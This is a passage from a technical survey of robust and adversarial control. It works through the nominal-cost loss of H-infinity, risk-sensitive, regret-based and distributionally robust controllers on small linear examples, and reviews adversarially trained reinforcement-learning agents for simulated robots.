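| γ | Design | F | Nominal cost | Nominal loss | H-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best fixed gain (LQR) | −0.618 | 1.618 | 0 | 1.902 |
| 2 | Central controller | −0.758 | 1.673 | 3.4% | 1.655 |
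| 1.5 | Best fixed gain | −0.894 | 1.820 | 12.5% | 1.500 |
| 1.5 | Central controller | −0.932 | 1.877 | 16.0% | 1.467 |

At γ = 2, LQR already meets the constraint, so the exact problem has no nominal loss. The central controller nevertheless loses 3.4 percent, all of it due to the bound. At γ = 1.5 some loss is unavoidable for a fixed gain, and the bound raises it from 12.5 to 16.0 percent. (A controller with memory could bring the exact figure below 12.5 percent.)

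The bound leads to a different gain because its error is largest for loops close to the limit. At γ = 2, the bound is 1.921 for LQR, 19 percent above the true cost, and 1.758 for the central controller, 5 percent above. The central controller therefore has the lower bound, even though LQR has the lower true cost. The distortion is small when the limit is loose. In an example by Pai and colleagues, the LQR loop has a norm of 0.77 and the limit is 3.5, and the bound moves the optimal gain only from −0.414 to −0.419.

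Since the central controller is more robust than required, a designer can recover some of the loss by computing it for a looser level. In the one-state system, the central controller for γ = 1.562 has a norm of exactly 1.5 and the same cost as the best fixed gain, 1.820. This recovers the whole loss because a single number describes the controller, and varying γ produces all the efficient gains. In larger systems, the central controllers form a single curve in a many-dimensional space, and the exact optimum may not lie on it.

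### Entropy and aversion to risk

The central controller also has two interpretations in which it is exactly optimal. Both use a different increasing function of P, −γ² ln det(I − γ⁻²P), which equals an integral over frequencies:

−(γ²/2π) ∫ ln det( I − γ⁻² T(e^jω)\* T(e^jω) ) dω, with ω running from −π to π

Control theorists call this integral the *entropy* of the closed loop. A disturbance at a frequency where the loop amplifies by a factor g contributes g² to the squared H2 norm and −γ² ln(1 − g²/γ²) to the entropy, which expands to g² + g⁴/(2γ²) plus further positive terms. The difference is small where g is far below γ and grows without limit as g approaches γ. With LQR at γ = 2, a disturbance that flips sign at every step contributes 0.80 instead of 0.72, while a constant one contributes 9.4 instead of 3.6. Minimising entropy therefore lowers the peak amplification but raises the average.

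The other interpretation involves no adversary. Peter Whittle and others studied *risk-sensitive* control, which minimises

(2/β) (1/T) ln E exp[ (β/2) × total cost over T steps ]

as T grows. For small β, this is approximately the average cost plus β/4 times the variance of the total cost per step. A positive β describes a designer who dislikes expensive runs more than they like cheap ones. Glover and Doyle showed in 1988 that the expression is finite only for loops with an H-infinity norm below 1/√β. Zhang and colleagues derive its value for such loops, and it is the entropy at γ = 1/√β. The problem has no explicit constraint, yet every controller with a finite cost has a guaranteed attenuation level.

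For the one-state system, γ = 2 corresponds to β = 0.25. The risk-sensitive cost is 2.62 for LQR and 2.32 for the central controller. Moving from LQR to the central controller raises the average cost by 3.4 percent and lowers the variance of the total cost per step by about 10 percent, from 7.0 to 6.3. If only the average and variance counted, the risk-sensitive costs would be almost equal, at 2.06 for LQR and 2.07 for the central controller. The central controller's advantage comes from the higher-order terms, which depend mostly on rare runs with very high cost. The central controller is exactly optimal for a designer with this particular aversion to risk, who would therefore accept the 3.4 percent increase. A designer who cares only about the average cost and meeting the limit of 2 has no reason to accept it.

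### The Nash game of Limebeer, Anderson and Hendel

In the game behind the central controller, the two players have exactly opposite interests. In 1994 David Limebeer, Brian Anderson and Benoit Hendel gave them separate objectives. The disturbance still maximises the output energy minus γ² times its own energy, but the controller minimises the quadratic cost. A solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Two coupled Riccati equations, one for each player, describe it.

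The equilibrium guarantees the attenuation level exactly, and each strategy is an exact best response to the other. But the controller minimises its cost against the equilibrium disturbance rather than in the nominal environment. *A Riccati Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Closed-Loop Games for Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this limitation explicit for its own version of the game, and does not claim that the equilibrium controller has the lowest nominal cost among those that meet γ. The comparison between controllers is also narrower than in the constrained problem, because the disturbance's strategy stays fixed when the controller changes, whereas a real adversary would respond.

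In the one-state system, if both players use linear feedback on the state, the equilibrium at γ = 2 has F = −0.773, a nominal cost of 1.685 and a norm of 1.635. At γ = 1.5, it has F = −0.942 and a nominal cost of 1.893. The nominal losses are 4.1 and 17.0 percent, slightly more than the central controller's. As in the zero-sum game, designing for an adversary makes the controller more aggressive than is optimal for ordinary noise.

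Coupled Riccati equations may also have no solution. Shen and colleagues study systems with infinitely many states, such as the temperature along a heated rod, over a fixed period. They prove that a solution exists for every γ if the period is short enough. For longer periods they have to assume that one exists, except in one heat-equation model, where they prove it for γ = 0.09.

### Keeping the guarantee while learning

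All these methods start from a known model. Reinforcement learning instead improves a policy in steps that follow the gradient of its cost. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveys this approach for linear control. The approach needs no auxiliary matrices such as X and Y, which makes it easier to apply to large systems, and it still works when the designer restricts the controller's structure in a way that no convex formulation can handle. But a controller that learns while operating a real machine should meet the robustness constraint at every step of learning, not only at the end.

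In ordinary LQR, the cost rises to infinity as the gain approaches the edge of the stable set, so a sufficiently short step that lowers the cost cannot cross the edge. The bound used in mixed design can stay finite at the edge of the admissible set. In the one-state system at γ = 2, the admissible gains run from −0.577 to −1.214. At −0.577, the weaker end, the bound is 2.31, compared with a minimum of 1.758. Just beyond that end, the equation for P_F has no real solution. A step may therefore cross the edge without the bound rising first.

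Zhang and colleagues studied three ways of updating the gain. With the shorthand E = (R + BᵀMB)F + BᵀMA and a step size η, these are:

| Update | New gain | Proven to keep the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | F − 2ηEΔ | No |
| Natural gradient | F − 2ηE | Yes, if η ≤ 1/(2‖R + BᵀMB‖) |
| Gauss-Newton | F − 2η(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹E | Yes, if η ≤ 1/2 |

The matrix Δ measures how strongly noise excites each direction of the state in the presence of the adversary. The natural-gradient and Gauss-Newton updates always keep the gain in the admissible set without checking the constraint or projecting the gain. Zhang and colleagues call this property *implicit regularisation*.

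The proof rests on the fact that the matrix P of the old gain can also vouch for the new one. By the bounded real lemma, a gain F meets the constraint if some positive definite P below γ²I satisfies

Q + FᵀRF + (A + BF)ᵀ M (A + BF) < P

where M is computed from P. For the old gain and its own P, the two sides are equal. A full Gauss-Newton step (η = 1/2) moves to the gain that minimises the left side for this M, so the left side cannot rise above P. A small adjustment to P then makes the inequality strict. Shorter steps end between the old gain and the new one, and they are safe as well because the left side is convex in F when M is fixed. A similar calculation covers the natural gradient.

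In the one-state system with γ = 2, the starting point F = −0.6 gives P = 2 and M = 4. The full Gauss-Newton step gives F = −4/5 = −0.8, for which the left side of the inequality is 1.8. The next two steps give −0.760 and −0.758. Over these steps, P falls from 2 to 1.767 and then 1.758, while the norm falls from 1.94 to 1.60 and then rises to 1.65, always staying below 2.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the plain gradient can offer the same protection. In the one-state system, the difficulty is that Δ, which the other two updates omit, grows without limit as the gain approaches −0.577. The length of the plain gradient step also grows without limit, so any fixed step size is too large from some starting points.

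This result requires a first gain that already meets the constraint, and its proof assumes that the learner computes each update exactly. Without a model, the learner must estimate the updates from trials, and the safe ones are harder to estimate. Randomly perturbing the gain gives an estimate of the plain gradient, but the natural gradient also requires Δ, which Zhang and colleagues didn't know how to estimate directly from such trials. They propose learning it through the related zero-sum game instead. They had no direct estimate for the Gauss-Newton update.

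Zhang and colleagues prove that both safe updates converge to the central controller. The squared size of E, averaged over N steps, falls in proportion to 1/N, and convergence is much faster near the optimum. Their analysis covers a single channel and allows for *stationary points*, where the gradient is zero, that are not optimal. Pai and colleagues show that no such points exist, even with two channels, if the noise excites every state directly. Their proof uses the change of variables from gains to pairs (X, Y). A descent direction in the convex problem corresponds to one in the original problem, so the gradient can be zero only at the global minimum. This property, which they call benign nonconvexity, holds for the upper bound when the state is measured exactly. It does not extend to the true average cost under the constraint, or to controllers that rely on noisy measurements.

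### A gravitational-wave detector

In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, Ian MacMillan and Lee McCuller apply mixed design to LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. LIGO uses laser light to measure tiny changes in the length of its arms. More than 300 controllers in each detector hold its optics in place, but they also add noise. One of them corrects a rotation of the mirrors at the Hanford site. If it acts too weakly, ground motion turns the mirrors, and in the extreme case the detector stops working. If it acts too strongly, it passes sensor noise on to the mirrors and hides faint signals. The resulting noise is *bilinear*, meaning that it is proportional to the product of the remaining mirror motion and the controller's own corrections.

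The design therefore has two measures of nominal performance, the root-mean-square (RMS) motion of the mirrors and the loss of range. Range is the distance at which LIGO can detect the merger of two neutron stars. MacMillan and McCuller compute the LQG controller that minimizes a weighted sum of the two measures, and they vary the weight to get a Pareto frontier. All of these controllers have phase margins below 10 degrees, whereas engineers usually require at least 30.

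MacMillan and McCuller enforce a larger margin by limiting the peak of |G/(1 − G)|, where G is the combined gain of controller and mirror around the loop. The loop becomes unstable if G reaches 1, and the peak shows how close G comes to 1. A limit of γ on the peak guarantees a phase margin of about 1/γ radians, so γ = 1.27 gives 45 degrees. The problem then has two channels, one for noise performance and one for the stability margin. They add the limit to the LQG problem because the central controller for the margin channel, whose equations contain no information about the actual noise, would be useless here. They then lower γ step by step until their solver stops converging, at a margin of about 45 degrees. The solver cannot separate the two channels completely, so the limit it enforces is somewhat stricter than the margin requires.

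At the same phase margin as LIGO's current hand-tuned controller, the best designs reduce the loss of range by about a factor of ten and RMS motion by up to about a factor of four. These figures come from a model fitted to measurements at Hanford, not from tests in the operating detector.

The hand-tuned controller was not a nominal optimum, so premise 1 fails in this comparison. The robust designs do have worse nominal performance than the LQG controllers, which are nominal optima for their weights. For any given weight, the noise rises as the phase margin increases.

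## How large the nominal loss is in linear control

In mixed design, the designer learns the nominal loss only after computing the controller. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines which properties of a linear system make that loss large or small, and Lee and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy measurements in 2023. Both papers use the game described earlier, in which an adversary adds δ to the random noise w and is penalized γ² per unit of energy in δ. When the state is measured exactly, the optimal response is the central H-infinity controller at level γ, so the results also apply to that standard design.

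### Why the loss shrinks as γ⁻⁴

In matrix form, the adversary's best disturbance is

δ = Δ(Ax + Bu + w), with Δ = (γ²I − P_γ)⁻¹P_γ

Adding δ has the same effect as multiplying A, B and the noise by I + Δ. The robust controller is therefore optimal for a system in which every deviation grows slightly more than it really does. In the one-state system, Δ is 11.5 percent at γ = 4 and 2.6 percent at γ = 8. When γ is large, Δ is close to P/γ², where P is the LQR matrix, so doubling γ divides Δ by about four.

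The gains differ for the same reason. LQR weights the next state by P and the central controller weights it by M. Subtracting the two optimality conditions gives

F_γ − F\* = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ Bᵀ(M − P)(A + BF\*)

M − P and the difference between the gains both shrink in proportion to γ⁻². By the formula given earlier, the nominal loss is a weighted square of the gain difference, so it shrinks in proportion to γ⁻⁴. The square appears because LQR minimises the average cost, which is almost flat near its minimum.

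The one-state system, with A, B, Q and R equal to 1 and noise of variance 1, allows a check:

| γ | Difference from LQR gain | Nominal loss | H-infinity norm | Adversary's energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.0547 | 1.655 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.0294 | 0.00259 | 1.840 | 0.0156 |
| 8 | 0.0071 | 0.00015 | 1.887 | 0.0008 |

The first doubling of γ divides the loss by 21 and the second by 17. Later doublings divide it by almost exactly 16, as the theory predicts. For large γ the loss is close to 0.613/γ⁴.

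Near the LQR gain, the nominal cost rises with the square of the difference in gains, but the H-infinity norm changes in proportion to the difference itself because it has no minimum there. A small move away from LQR therefore improves the norm by much more than it raises the cost. At γ = 4, the nominal cost rises by 0.16 percent and the norm falls by 3.3 percent from its LQR value of 1.902. At γ = 2, the cost is 3.4 percent above its LQR value and the norm is 13 percent below. Each further reduction in the norm raises the nominal cost by more than the last.

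### From a price to a budget

Lee and colleagues prove their bounds for an adversary whose disturbance energy is penalized at a fixed rate, set by γ. To find the controller when that energy is instead limited to ε per step, they adjust γ by bisection until the adversary's best disturbance uses exactly ε per step. The resulting γ depends on the intensity of the random noise as well as on ε, so the robust gain also depends on that intensity, although the LQR gain does not.

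For the budgeted problem, they only conjecture that the loss depends on the system in the same way, and they support this with simulations. In the one-state system, the budget that corresponds to each γ is easy to compute and is given in the last column of the table. For small budgets, ε also shrinks as γ⁻⁴, so the nominal loss is proportional to the budget, at about 0.2ε.

A budget of 0.1, a tenth of the energy of the random noise, corresponds to γ = 2.74. Designing for it raises the nominal cost by 0.8 percent and lowers the cost under the budgeted adversary by only 1.0 percent, from 2.95 to 2.92. Both effects are small because designing for a weak adversary changes the controller little. The benefit is larger if the real disturbance is worse than the budget allows, since the same controller lowers the H-infinity norm by 7 percent.

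### Controllability

Lee and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the loss for systems with several states. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction and the system's other properties stay fixed, the upper bound is proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν) and the lower bound to σ²η²/γ⁴. Here ν measures how well the input can steer the state, and η measures how strongly disturbances accumulate under LQR.

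A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it from rest to any desired state. The *controllability gramian* shows how hard this is:

W = Σ AᵗBBᵀ(Aᵗ)ᵀ, summed over the available steps

Reaching a state v from rest requires an input energy of at least vᵀW⁻¹v. If ν, the smallest singular value of W, is small, then moving the state even slightly in at least one direction takes a lot of energy.

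In a one-state system controllability depends only on the strength b of the actuator. With x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t) + w(t) and γ = 4, the central controller has the following losses:

| Actuator strength b | LQR cost | Nominal loss | Loss in percent | Lowest achievable γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.562 | 0.0521 | 2.0 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.00259 | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.207 | 0.00019 | 0.016 | 1.12 |

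Halving the actuator's strength from 1 to 0.5 makes the loss 20 times as large. A weaker actuator lets deviations persist longer, so an adversary facing the same penalty per unit of energy can do more harm, and a level of 4 is closer to the limit of what any controller can achieve.

Both papers test the effect on a double integrator, a simple model of a moving object. At each step the position increases by h times the velocity. The input changes only the velocity, but disturbances act directly on both position and velocity. To move the position by one unit and end at rest, the controller has to push with a force of 1/h and then brake with the same force, which takes an energy of 2/h². This is 2 at h = 1 and about 89 at h = 0.15. An adversary can move the position by one unit with an energy of 1, whatever the value of h.

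Lee and colleagues designed controllers for adversary budgets from 0 to 0.1 and computed the cost of each with no adversary and with a budget of 0.1. As h increased, the trade-off curve between the two costs narrowed steadily, meaning that the nominal and robust designs moved closer together. Both costs also fell at first, but they stopped improving beyond some value of h because a strong link between velocity and position also carries velocity errors into the position.

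The lower bound depends on a second gramian, which replaces A with the LQR closed loop A + BF\* and the input with the disturbance. This gramian equals the covariance of the state under unit white noise, and η is its largest singular value. If η is large, disturbances accumulate in some direction under LQR, and the robust controller has to differ more from LQR to prevent this.

The lower bound is more informative than the upper bound. In the one-state system with b = 1, the lower bound is 0.00108 at γ = 4, about two-fifths of the true loss. The upper bound contains an unspecified constant and high powers of several system properties, so it shows the direction of an effect better than its size. It also applies only when γ is well above its minimum. In the one-state system, that threshold is about 2.5, where the true loss is already down to 1.2 percent. The γ⁻⁴ rule fails near the minimum γ,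 where the upper bound's formula grows without limit but the true loss never exceeds 0.38.

### Observability

When sensors measure only part of the state, the controller has to estimate the rest, and a robust estimator also has a nominal loss. A system is *observable* if the measurements over several steps determine its state. The *observability gramian* is the sum of (Aᵀ)ᵗCᵀCAᵗ over time steps t, and its smallest singular value measures how strongly the hardest-to-observe direction of the state affects the measurements.

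Estimation is the mathematical dual of control. The equation for the estimation error has the same form as the equation for a controlled state, with Aᵀ in place of A and Cᵀ in place of B. In estimation, the nominal optimum is the Kalman filter, and the loss is the increase in its mean squared error. Lee and colleagues use the duality to show that, when the adversary disturbs only the state, the upper bound on this loss grows as observability gets worse.

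They computed the loss for a system with a single state x, a = 0.9, and measurement y = cx plus noise, with γ fixed at 4. The loss grew as c became smaller. The lower bound followed the true value closely, while the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high, which they attribute to conservative estimates of how solutions of Riccati equations change. Their lower bound for systems with several states is weaker. It becomes negative when γ is large, which makes it uninformative because the loss is never negative.

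Combining control and estimation is harder than in LQG, where the designer can compute the gain and the filter separately. An optimal adversary exploits the estimation error to raise future costs, which couples the two problems. Lee and colleagues alternate between solving each problem until the solutions converge. This worked well in practice, but they know of no method proven to converge. In the double integrator with only the position measured, a small h makes the velocity hard to observe and the position hard to control. Together, these weaknesses made the trade-off more severe than for control or estimation alone.

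A second experiment varied observability without changing the machine, a cart that balances a pole. A camera tracks one point on the pole, and the measurement is the cart's position plus ℓ₀ sin θ, where ℓ₀ is the point's distance from the pivot and θ is the pole's angle. The lower the point, the less a tilt changes the measurement. In the linearised model, the trade-off between nominal and adversarial cost was steeper for lower points.

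### Two simulations in which the robust controller won

Lee and colleagues then ran the pole-balancing controllers on the nonlinear equations of motion, with small random forces and no adversary. They had designed the controllers for a linear model with time steps of 0.04 seconds. With the camera at 85, 90 and 95 percent of the pole's length, the adversarially robust controller had a clearly lower average cost than LQG. A mixed H2/H-infinity controller did about as well as the robust one. The advantage over LQG was largest when the camera was lowest, where the linear theory predicts the largest nominal loss.

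This does not contradict the theory, because premise 3 fails. LQG was optimal for the linear model, but the test used the nonlinear system. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to linearisation errors, which they had meant to cover by letting the design adversary disturb every state and measurement. The noise may also have contributed, because it entered the simulation only through the input, whereas the theory behind the LQG design requires some sensor noise. Finding the nominal loss would require a comparison with the best controller for the nonlinear system.

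In a similar case from the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues simulated the pitch and speed of a linearised Boeing 747 with four controllers: H2, H-infinity, mixed, and one designed for an adversary with a budget of 0.5. Under zero-mean Gaussian noise, the environment the nominal designer assumed, the H2 controller had the lowest cost and the adversarially robust one was close behind. When the mean of the noise followed a slow sine wave, the adversarially robust controller did better than the other three. A slow drift resembles the constant disturbance that does the most harm in the one-state system, so this result fits the earlier calculation with correlated noise, in which the robust gain did better only when successive disturbances were similar.

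### Regret against perfect foresight

Some control theorists object that worst-case cost is the wrong quantity to minimise. Certain disturbances lead to a high cost under every controller, even one that knows them in advance. A design that minimises the worst-case cost concentrates on these disturbances, although it may reduce their cost only slightly, and handles others much less well than it could have.

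*Regret-optimal control* therefore compares the controller with a *clairvoyant* one that knows the whole disturbance sequence from the start. The regret is the controller's cost minus the clairvoyant controller's cost on the same sequence, and the designer minimises the largest regret. Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, write it as

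regret = (u − u°)ᵀ D (u − u°)

where u lists the inputs over the whole run, u° lists the clairvoyant inputs, and D is a fixed matrix of weights. Regret is thus a weighted squared distance from the ideal inputs.

When the noise law is known, subtracting the clairvoyant controller's cost does not change which controller is best, because the average of that cost is a constant. The nominal optimum is still LQR, and only the worst case changes.

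In the one-state system with b = 1, a clairvoyant controller pays 1 per unit of energy for a constant disturbance, because it has to cancel it with an equal and opposite input. It pays only 0.2 for a disturbance that flips sign at every step. For fixed gains, the largest cost and the largest regret are as follows:

| Fixed gain | F | Nominal cost | Largest cost per unit of energy | Largest regret per unit of energy |
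|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | −0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | −0.88 | 1.800 | 2.29 | 1.48 |
| H-infinity optimum | −1 | 2.000 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The H-infinity gain's constant cost of 2 is the best possible guarantee, but it is ten times what a clairvoyant controller would pay for the alternating disturbance. Minimising regret leads to a gentler gain. It cuts the nominal loss from 24 to 11 percent and raises the largest cost by 15 percent. (A controller with memory could lower the regret further.)

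Al Taha and Bitar describe the same trade-off in general terms. Regret designs can be less conservative than designs that minimise the worst-case expected cost, but their own worst-case expected cost may be higher. In their problem, the designer knows only that the mean and covariance of the noise distribution lie within given distances of nominal values. A set of possible distributions like this is called an *ambiguity set*. They show that the problem is equivalent to minimising the nominal cost plus two penalties, one for the controller's sensitivity to errors in the mean and one for its sensitivity to errors in the covariance. In their experiments with a limited sample of past disturbances, this method could outperform other data-driven designs on new disturbances, including regret designs based on a different kind of ambiguity set.

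One special case has no nominal loss. Suppose the nominal noise is independent from step to step, its mean is known exactly, and its covariance may differ from the nominal value by at most r in the spectral norm, which limits the change equally in every direction. The worst covariance then adds r to the variance in every direction. LQR does not depend on the covariance of independent noise, so it remains optimal in the worst case. Premise 4 therefore fails, and a designer who is uncertain only in this way can use LQR. A designer has a reason to depart from LQR when an adversary may concentrate extra energy in particular directions or correlate disturbances over time.

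### The worst probability law near the data

*Distributionally robust control* keeps cost as the measure but limits the adversary to choosing a probability law from an ambiguity set. The designer minimises the expected cost under the worst law in the set. A common ambiguity set is the *Wasserstein ball*, which contains every law within a distance r of the data. The distance between two laws is the smallest root-mean-square amount by which probability must move to turn one into the other.

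Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bound the loss of such a controller. They compare it with an *oracle* that knows the true law but, unlike a clairvoyant controller, not the individual disturbances. If the ball is large enough to contain the true law, then

true cost of the robust controller ≤ oracle's cost × (1 + 2r(2β + r)/λ)

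where β² is the largest variance of the sampled disturbances in any direction and λ is the smallest variance of the true ones. For small r the permitted loss grows in proportion to r, and for large r in proportion to r².

The proof has three steps. The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost, since the true law is in the ball. Its worst-case cost is at most the oracle's, because the robust controller minimizes worst-case cost. Finally, the gap between the oracle's worst-case cost and its true cost is bounded, because the oracle's cost depends on the noise law only through its covariance, and the covariances of two laws in the ball differ by at most 2r(2β + r).

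If all the variances are 1, the bound on the loss is 4 percent at r = 0.01, 42 percent at r = 0.1 and 600 percent at r = 1. A small radius therefore gives a useful guarantee, but it takes a great deal of data to ensure that such a small ball contains the true law. For small tolerances, the required number of samples grows as the tolerance to the power −d, where d is the number of random variables in the run. With ten such variables, halving the tolerance requires about a thousand times as many samples.

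Martin and Belgioioso tested the bound on a double integrator over five steps, with samples from a standard Gaussian distribution. They varied the radius from 0.0001 to 2 and the number of samples from 50 to 50,000. With larger sample sizes, the excess cost over the oracle increased steadily with the radius, and above a radius of about 0.01 it grew at nearly the same rate as the bound. With only 50 or 100 samples, the excess cost first fell as the radius increased, so a little robustness improved performance under the true distribution.

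In those small-sample cases, a nominal designer would have treated the sample as the true law and fitted the controller partly to chance patterns in it. Premise 3 fails here as it does for the pole, but the error is in the noise law rather than the dynamics. None of the controllers could beat the oracle, and the benefit disappeared with more data. The tests did not meet the theorem's conditions, because a Gaussian law has heavier tails than the theorem allows and the samples were far too few to guarantee that the ball contained the true law. The bound still often held when the true law lay outside the ball.

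### Regret against a controller that knows the law

Measuring regret against a controller with perfect foresight sets a standard that no real controller can meet. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) instead measures regret against the best causal controller that knows the noise law. It also assumes that the disturbances are drawn independently from one unknown law throughout the run, so the controller can learn about future disturbances from past ones.

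With a single decision there is nothing to learn, and the nominal controller already has the lowest worst-case regret. The true mean might lie on either side of the nominal mean, so moving the action towards one side would increase the regret on the other. Robustness is free in this case. Over several steps, the best controller among those linear in past disturbances (plus a constant) is

u(t) = Kx(t) + Hμ̂ + Λ(w̄ − μ̂)

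The gains K, H and Λ may change from step to step. The first two terms are the nominal controller, which assumes the disturbance has mean μ̂, and w̄ is the average disturbance observed so far. A controller given the true mean μ would apply Kx + Hμ. With Λ = 0 the controller makes no use of the observed disturbances, and with Λ = H it treats w̄ as the true mean.

The nominal loss comes from the last term. If the nominal law is correct, w̄ differs from μ̂ only by chance, and the correction adds useless control effort. After t disturbances, the average w̄ has covariance Σ̂/t, where Σ̂ is the nominal covariance. The extra cost at that step is therefore trace(DΛΣ̂Λᵀ)/t, where D is the weight on input errors. As long as Λ stays bounded, the loss per step falls in proportion to 1/t. If the nominal mean is wrong, a controller with Λ = 0 incurs extra cost from the error at every step. The design sets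 Λ to balance these two losses.

Fiechtner and Blanchet compare this with a controller that minimises worst-case cost over the same set of laws. The worst-case controller has the same form but uses a shifted mean θ in place of μ̂, so even its first action generally differs from the nominal one. Its nominal loss can also persist, because part of the error θ − μ̂ remains in the input unless Λ approaches H, however much data arrives.

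Fiechtner and Blanchet tested both designs on the sale of a large shareholding by a deadline, where each trade moves the price and the average price change is uncertain. The regret design had a much smaller worst-case regret than either the cost-based design or the nominal controller, with a comparatively modest increase in worst-case cost. Over longer horizons, its corrections approached those of a controller given the true distribution of price changes, while the cost-based design's corrections did not. Fiechtner and Blanchet have not published a proof of this convergence, and their optimality guarantee covers only linear corrections of this kind.

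### The worst fraction of runs

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at a level of 5 percent is the average cost over the worst 5 percent of cases under the assumed noise distribution, so it needs no adversary. At 100 percent it is the ordinary average, and as the level approaches zero it approaches the worst cost the noise can produce. Lee and colleagues list risk-aware designs of this type among the attempts to make robust control less conservative, and note that none of them quantified the nominal loss.

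In the one-state system, the nominal loss depends on whether the designer applies CVaR to single steps or to whole runs. With Gaussian noise and a fixed gain, the choice of gain scales the long-run distribution of single-step cost without changing its shape. The average cost of the worst 5 percent of steps is therefore a fixed multiple of the average cost of all steps. LQR minimises both, so applying CVaR to single steps causes no nominal loss.

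The shape of the distribution of a run's total cost does depend on the gain, because a gentler gain lets bad steps follow one another. The central controller at γ = 2 lowers the variance of this total but raises its mean. The mean grows in proportion to the number of steps and the spread only with its square root, so the mean matters more in longer runs. Over 1,000 steps, the worst 5 percent of runs cost about 1.80 per step with LQR and 1.84 with the central controller. A designer who uses CVaR for such runs should therefore choose a gain very close to LQR's, which keeps the nominal loss very small. However, CVaR doesn't protect against disturbances that are extremely unlikely under the assumed noise distribution, such as a steady push in one direction.

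## Agents trained against disturbing forces and altered actions

A designer can compute the nominal optimum for a linear system and measure how far a robust controller falls short of it. Nobody knows the nominal optimum for a simulated robot that learns to run, so experiments compare an adversarially trained agent with a *baseline*, an agent trained without an adversary, usually with the same algorithm. The adversarially trained agent can earn a higher or lower nominal reward than the baseline.

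Results also vary between training runs, because each run starts from random network weights and explores at random. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several *seeds*, the numbers that initialise the random choices, and report the average or best result.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied H-infinity control's game between controller and disturbance to neural-network policies. They wanted policies that would still work when the real machine differed from the simulator, and they borrowed the idea that an error in the model acts like an extra force. For example, if the floor has more friction than in the simulator, an extra force opposes the motion of the robot's feet. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya had already applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2005, before deep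 networks were in common use.

The method trains two agents in one simulation. The *protagonist* controls the robot's joints and receives the task's usual reward. The *adversary* pushes on chosen points of the robot and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Both observe the full state. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, the adversary pushes on the torso and both feet. It pushes on the feet of Walker2d, the single foot of Hopper, the centre of Swimmer, and the pole that a cart balances in InvertedPendulum.

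Training alternates between two phases:

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed. The robot runs with both agents active, and the protagonist uses the recorded runs to improve its policy for a set number of updates.
2. The protagonist's policy stays fixed, and the adversary improves in the same way.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist facing a fixed adversary could memorise how to counter it. Both agents and the baseline learn with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

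The learned attacks made physical sense. When the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up and risked leaving its track.

The game is adapted from H-infinity control, where the adversary is penalized γ² per unit of energy, but here the adversary can use any force up to a cap. The method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if the cap is zero. A very high cap makes training unstable, and in the extreme the protagonist can never complete the task. The method does not guarantee an attenuation level, because neither agent is certain to find its best response.

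Even with exact best responses, alternating training takes several rounds to settle. In the one-state system from earlier sections, suppose the adversary incurs the H-infinity penalty on its disturbance with γ = 2, and each player responds optimally to the other's last policy. If the adversary starts with no disturbance, the controller's first gain is the LQR gain, −0.618. Its next gains are −0.840, −0.718, −0.779 and −0.748, and they converge to −0.758, the gain of the central controller. The nominal loss rises from 0 to 8.2 percent, falls to 1.7, rises to 4.4 and settles at 3.4. A designer who stopped early could therefore measure a loss well above or below that of the finished design.

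### The best run and the average run

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method and tested them without an adversary. The best policy from adversarial training earned a higher reward than the best policy trained without an adversary on HalfCheetah (5444 versus 5093) and Walker2d (5854 versus 5418). It earned slightly less on Hopper (3590 versus 3614) and Swimmer (354 versus 358). On InvertedPendulum, both earned the maximum of 1000.

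According to the abstract, the method outperforms the baseline even without the adversary. Among the best policies, it does so on two of the five tasks. The standard deviations reported with the best policies' rewards, such as 44 and 97 on HalfCheetah, measure how much a single policy's reward varied, not whether the two methods would rank in the same order after another 50 training runs.

The averages over all 50 runs favour adversarial training more clearly. Pinto and colleagues plot these averages for four tasks and report a higher mean with adversarial training on each. They omit InvertedPendulum, which was easy for both methods. On Hopper, results also varied considerably less between runs.

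On Hopper and Swimmer, adversarial training improved the average run but not the best one. This could happen if it mainly made poor runs rarer. Failed runs are common in these tasks. On Walker2d, according to Pinto and colleagues, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produces a stable walk. The best of many runs is a better guide to what each method can achieve, but a designer with time for only one run can better judge what to expect from the average. Neither measure gives the nominal optimum except on InvertedPendulum, where the baseline already reaches it, so no gain is possible.

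Adversarially trained policies also outperformed the baseline in the disturbed tests. Pinto and colleagues tested each policy by freezing it and training a new adversary against it, and by changing the robot's mass and the floor's friction. The baseline's reward fell sharply when friction differed from its training value, while the adversarially trained policies lost less.

### Replacing or blending the agent's actions

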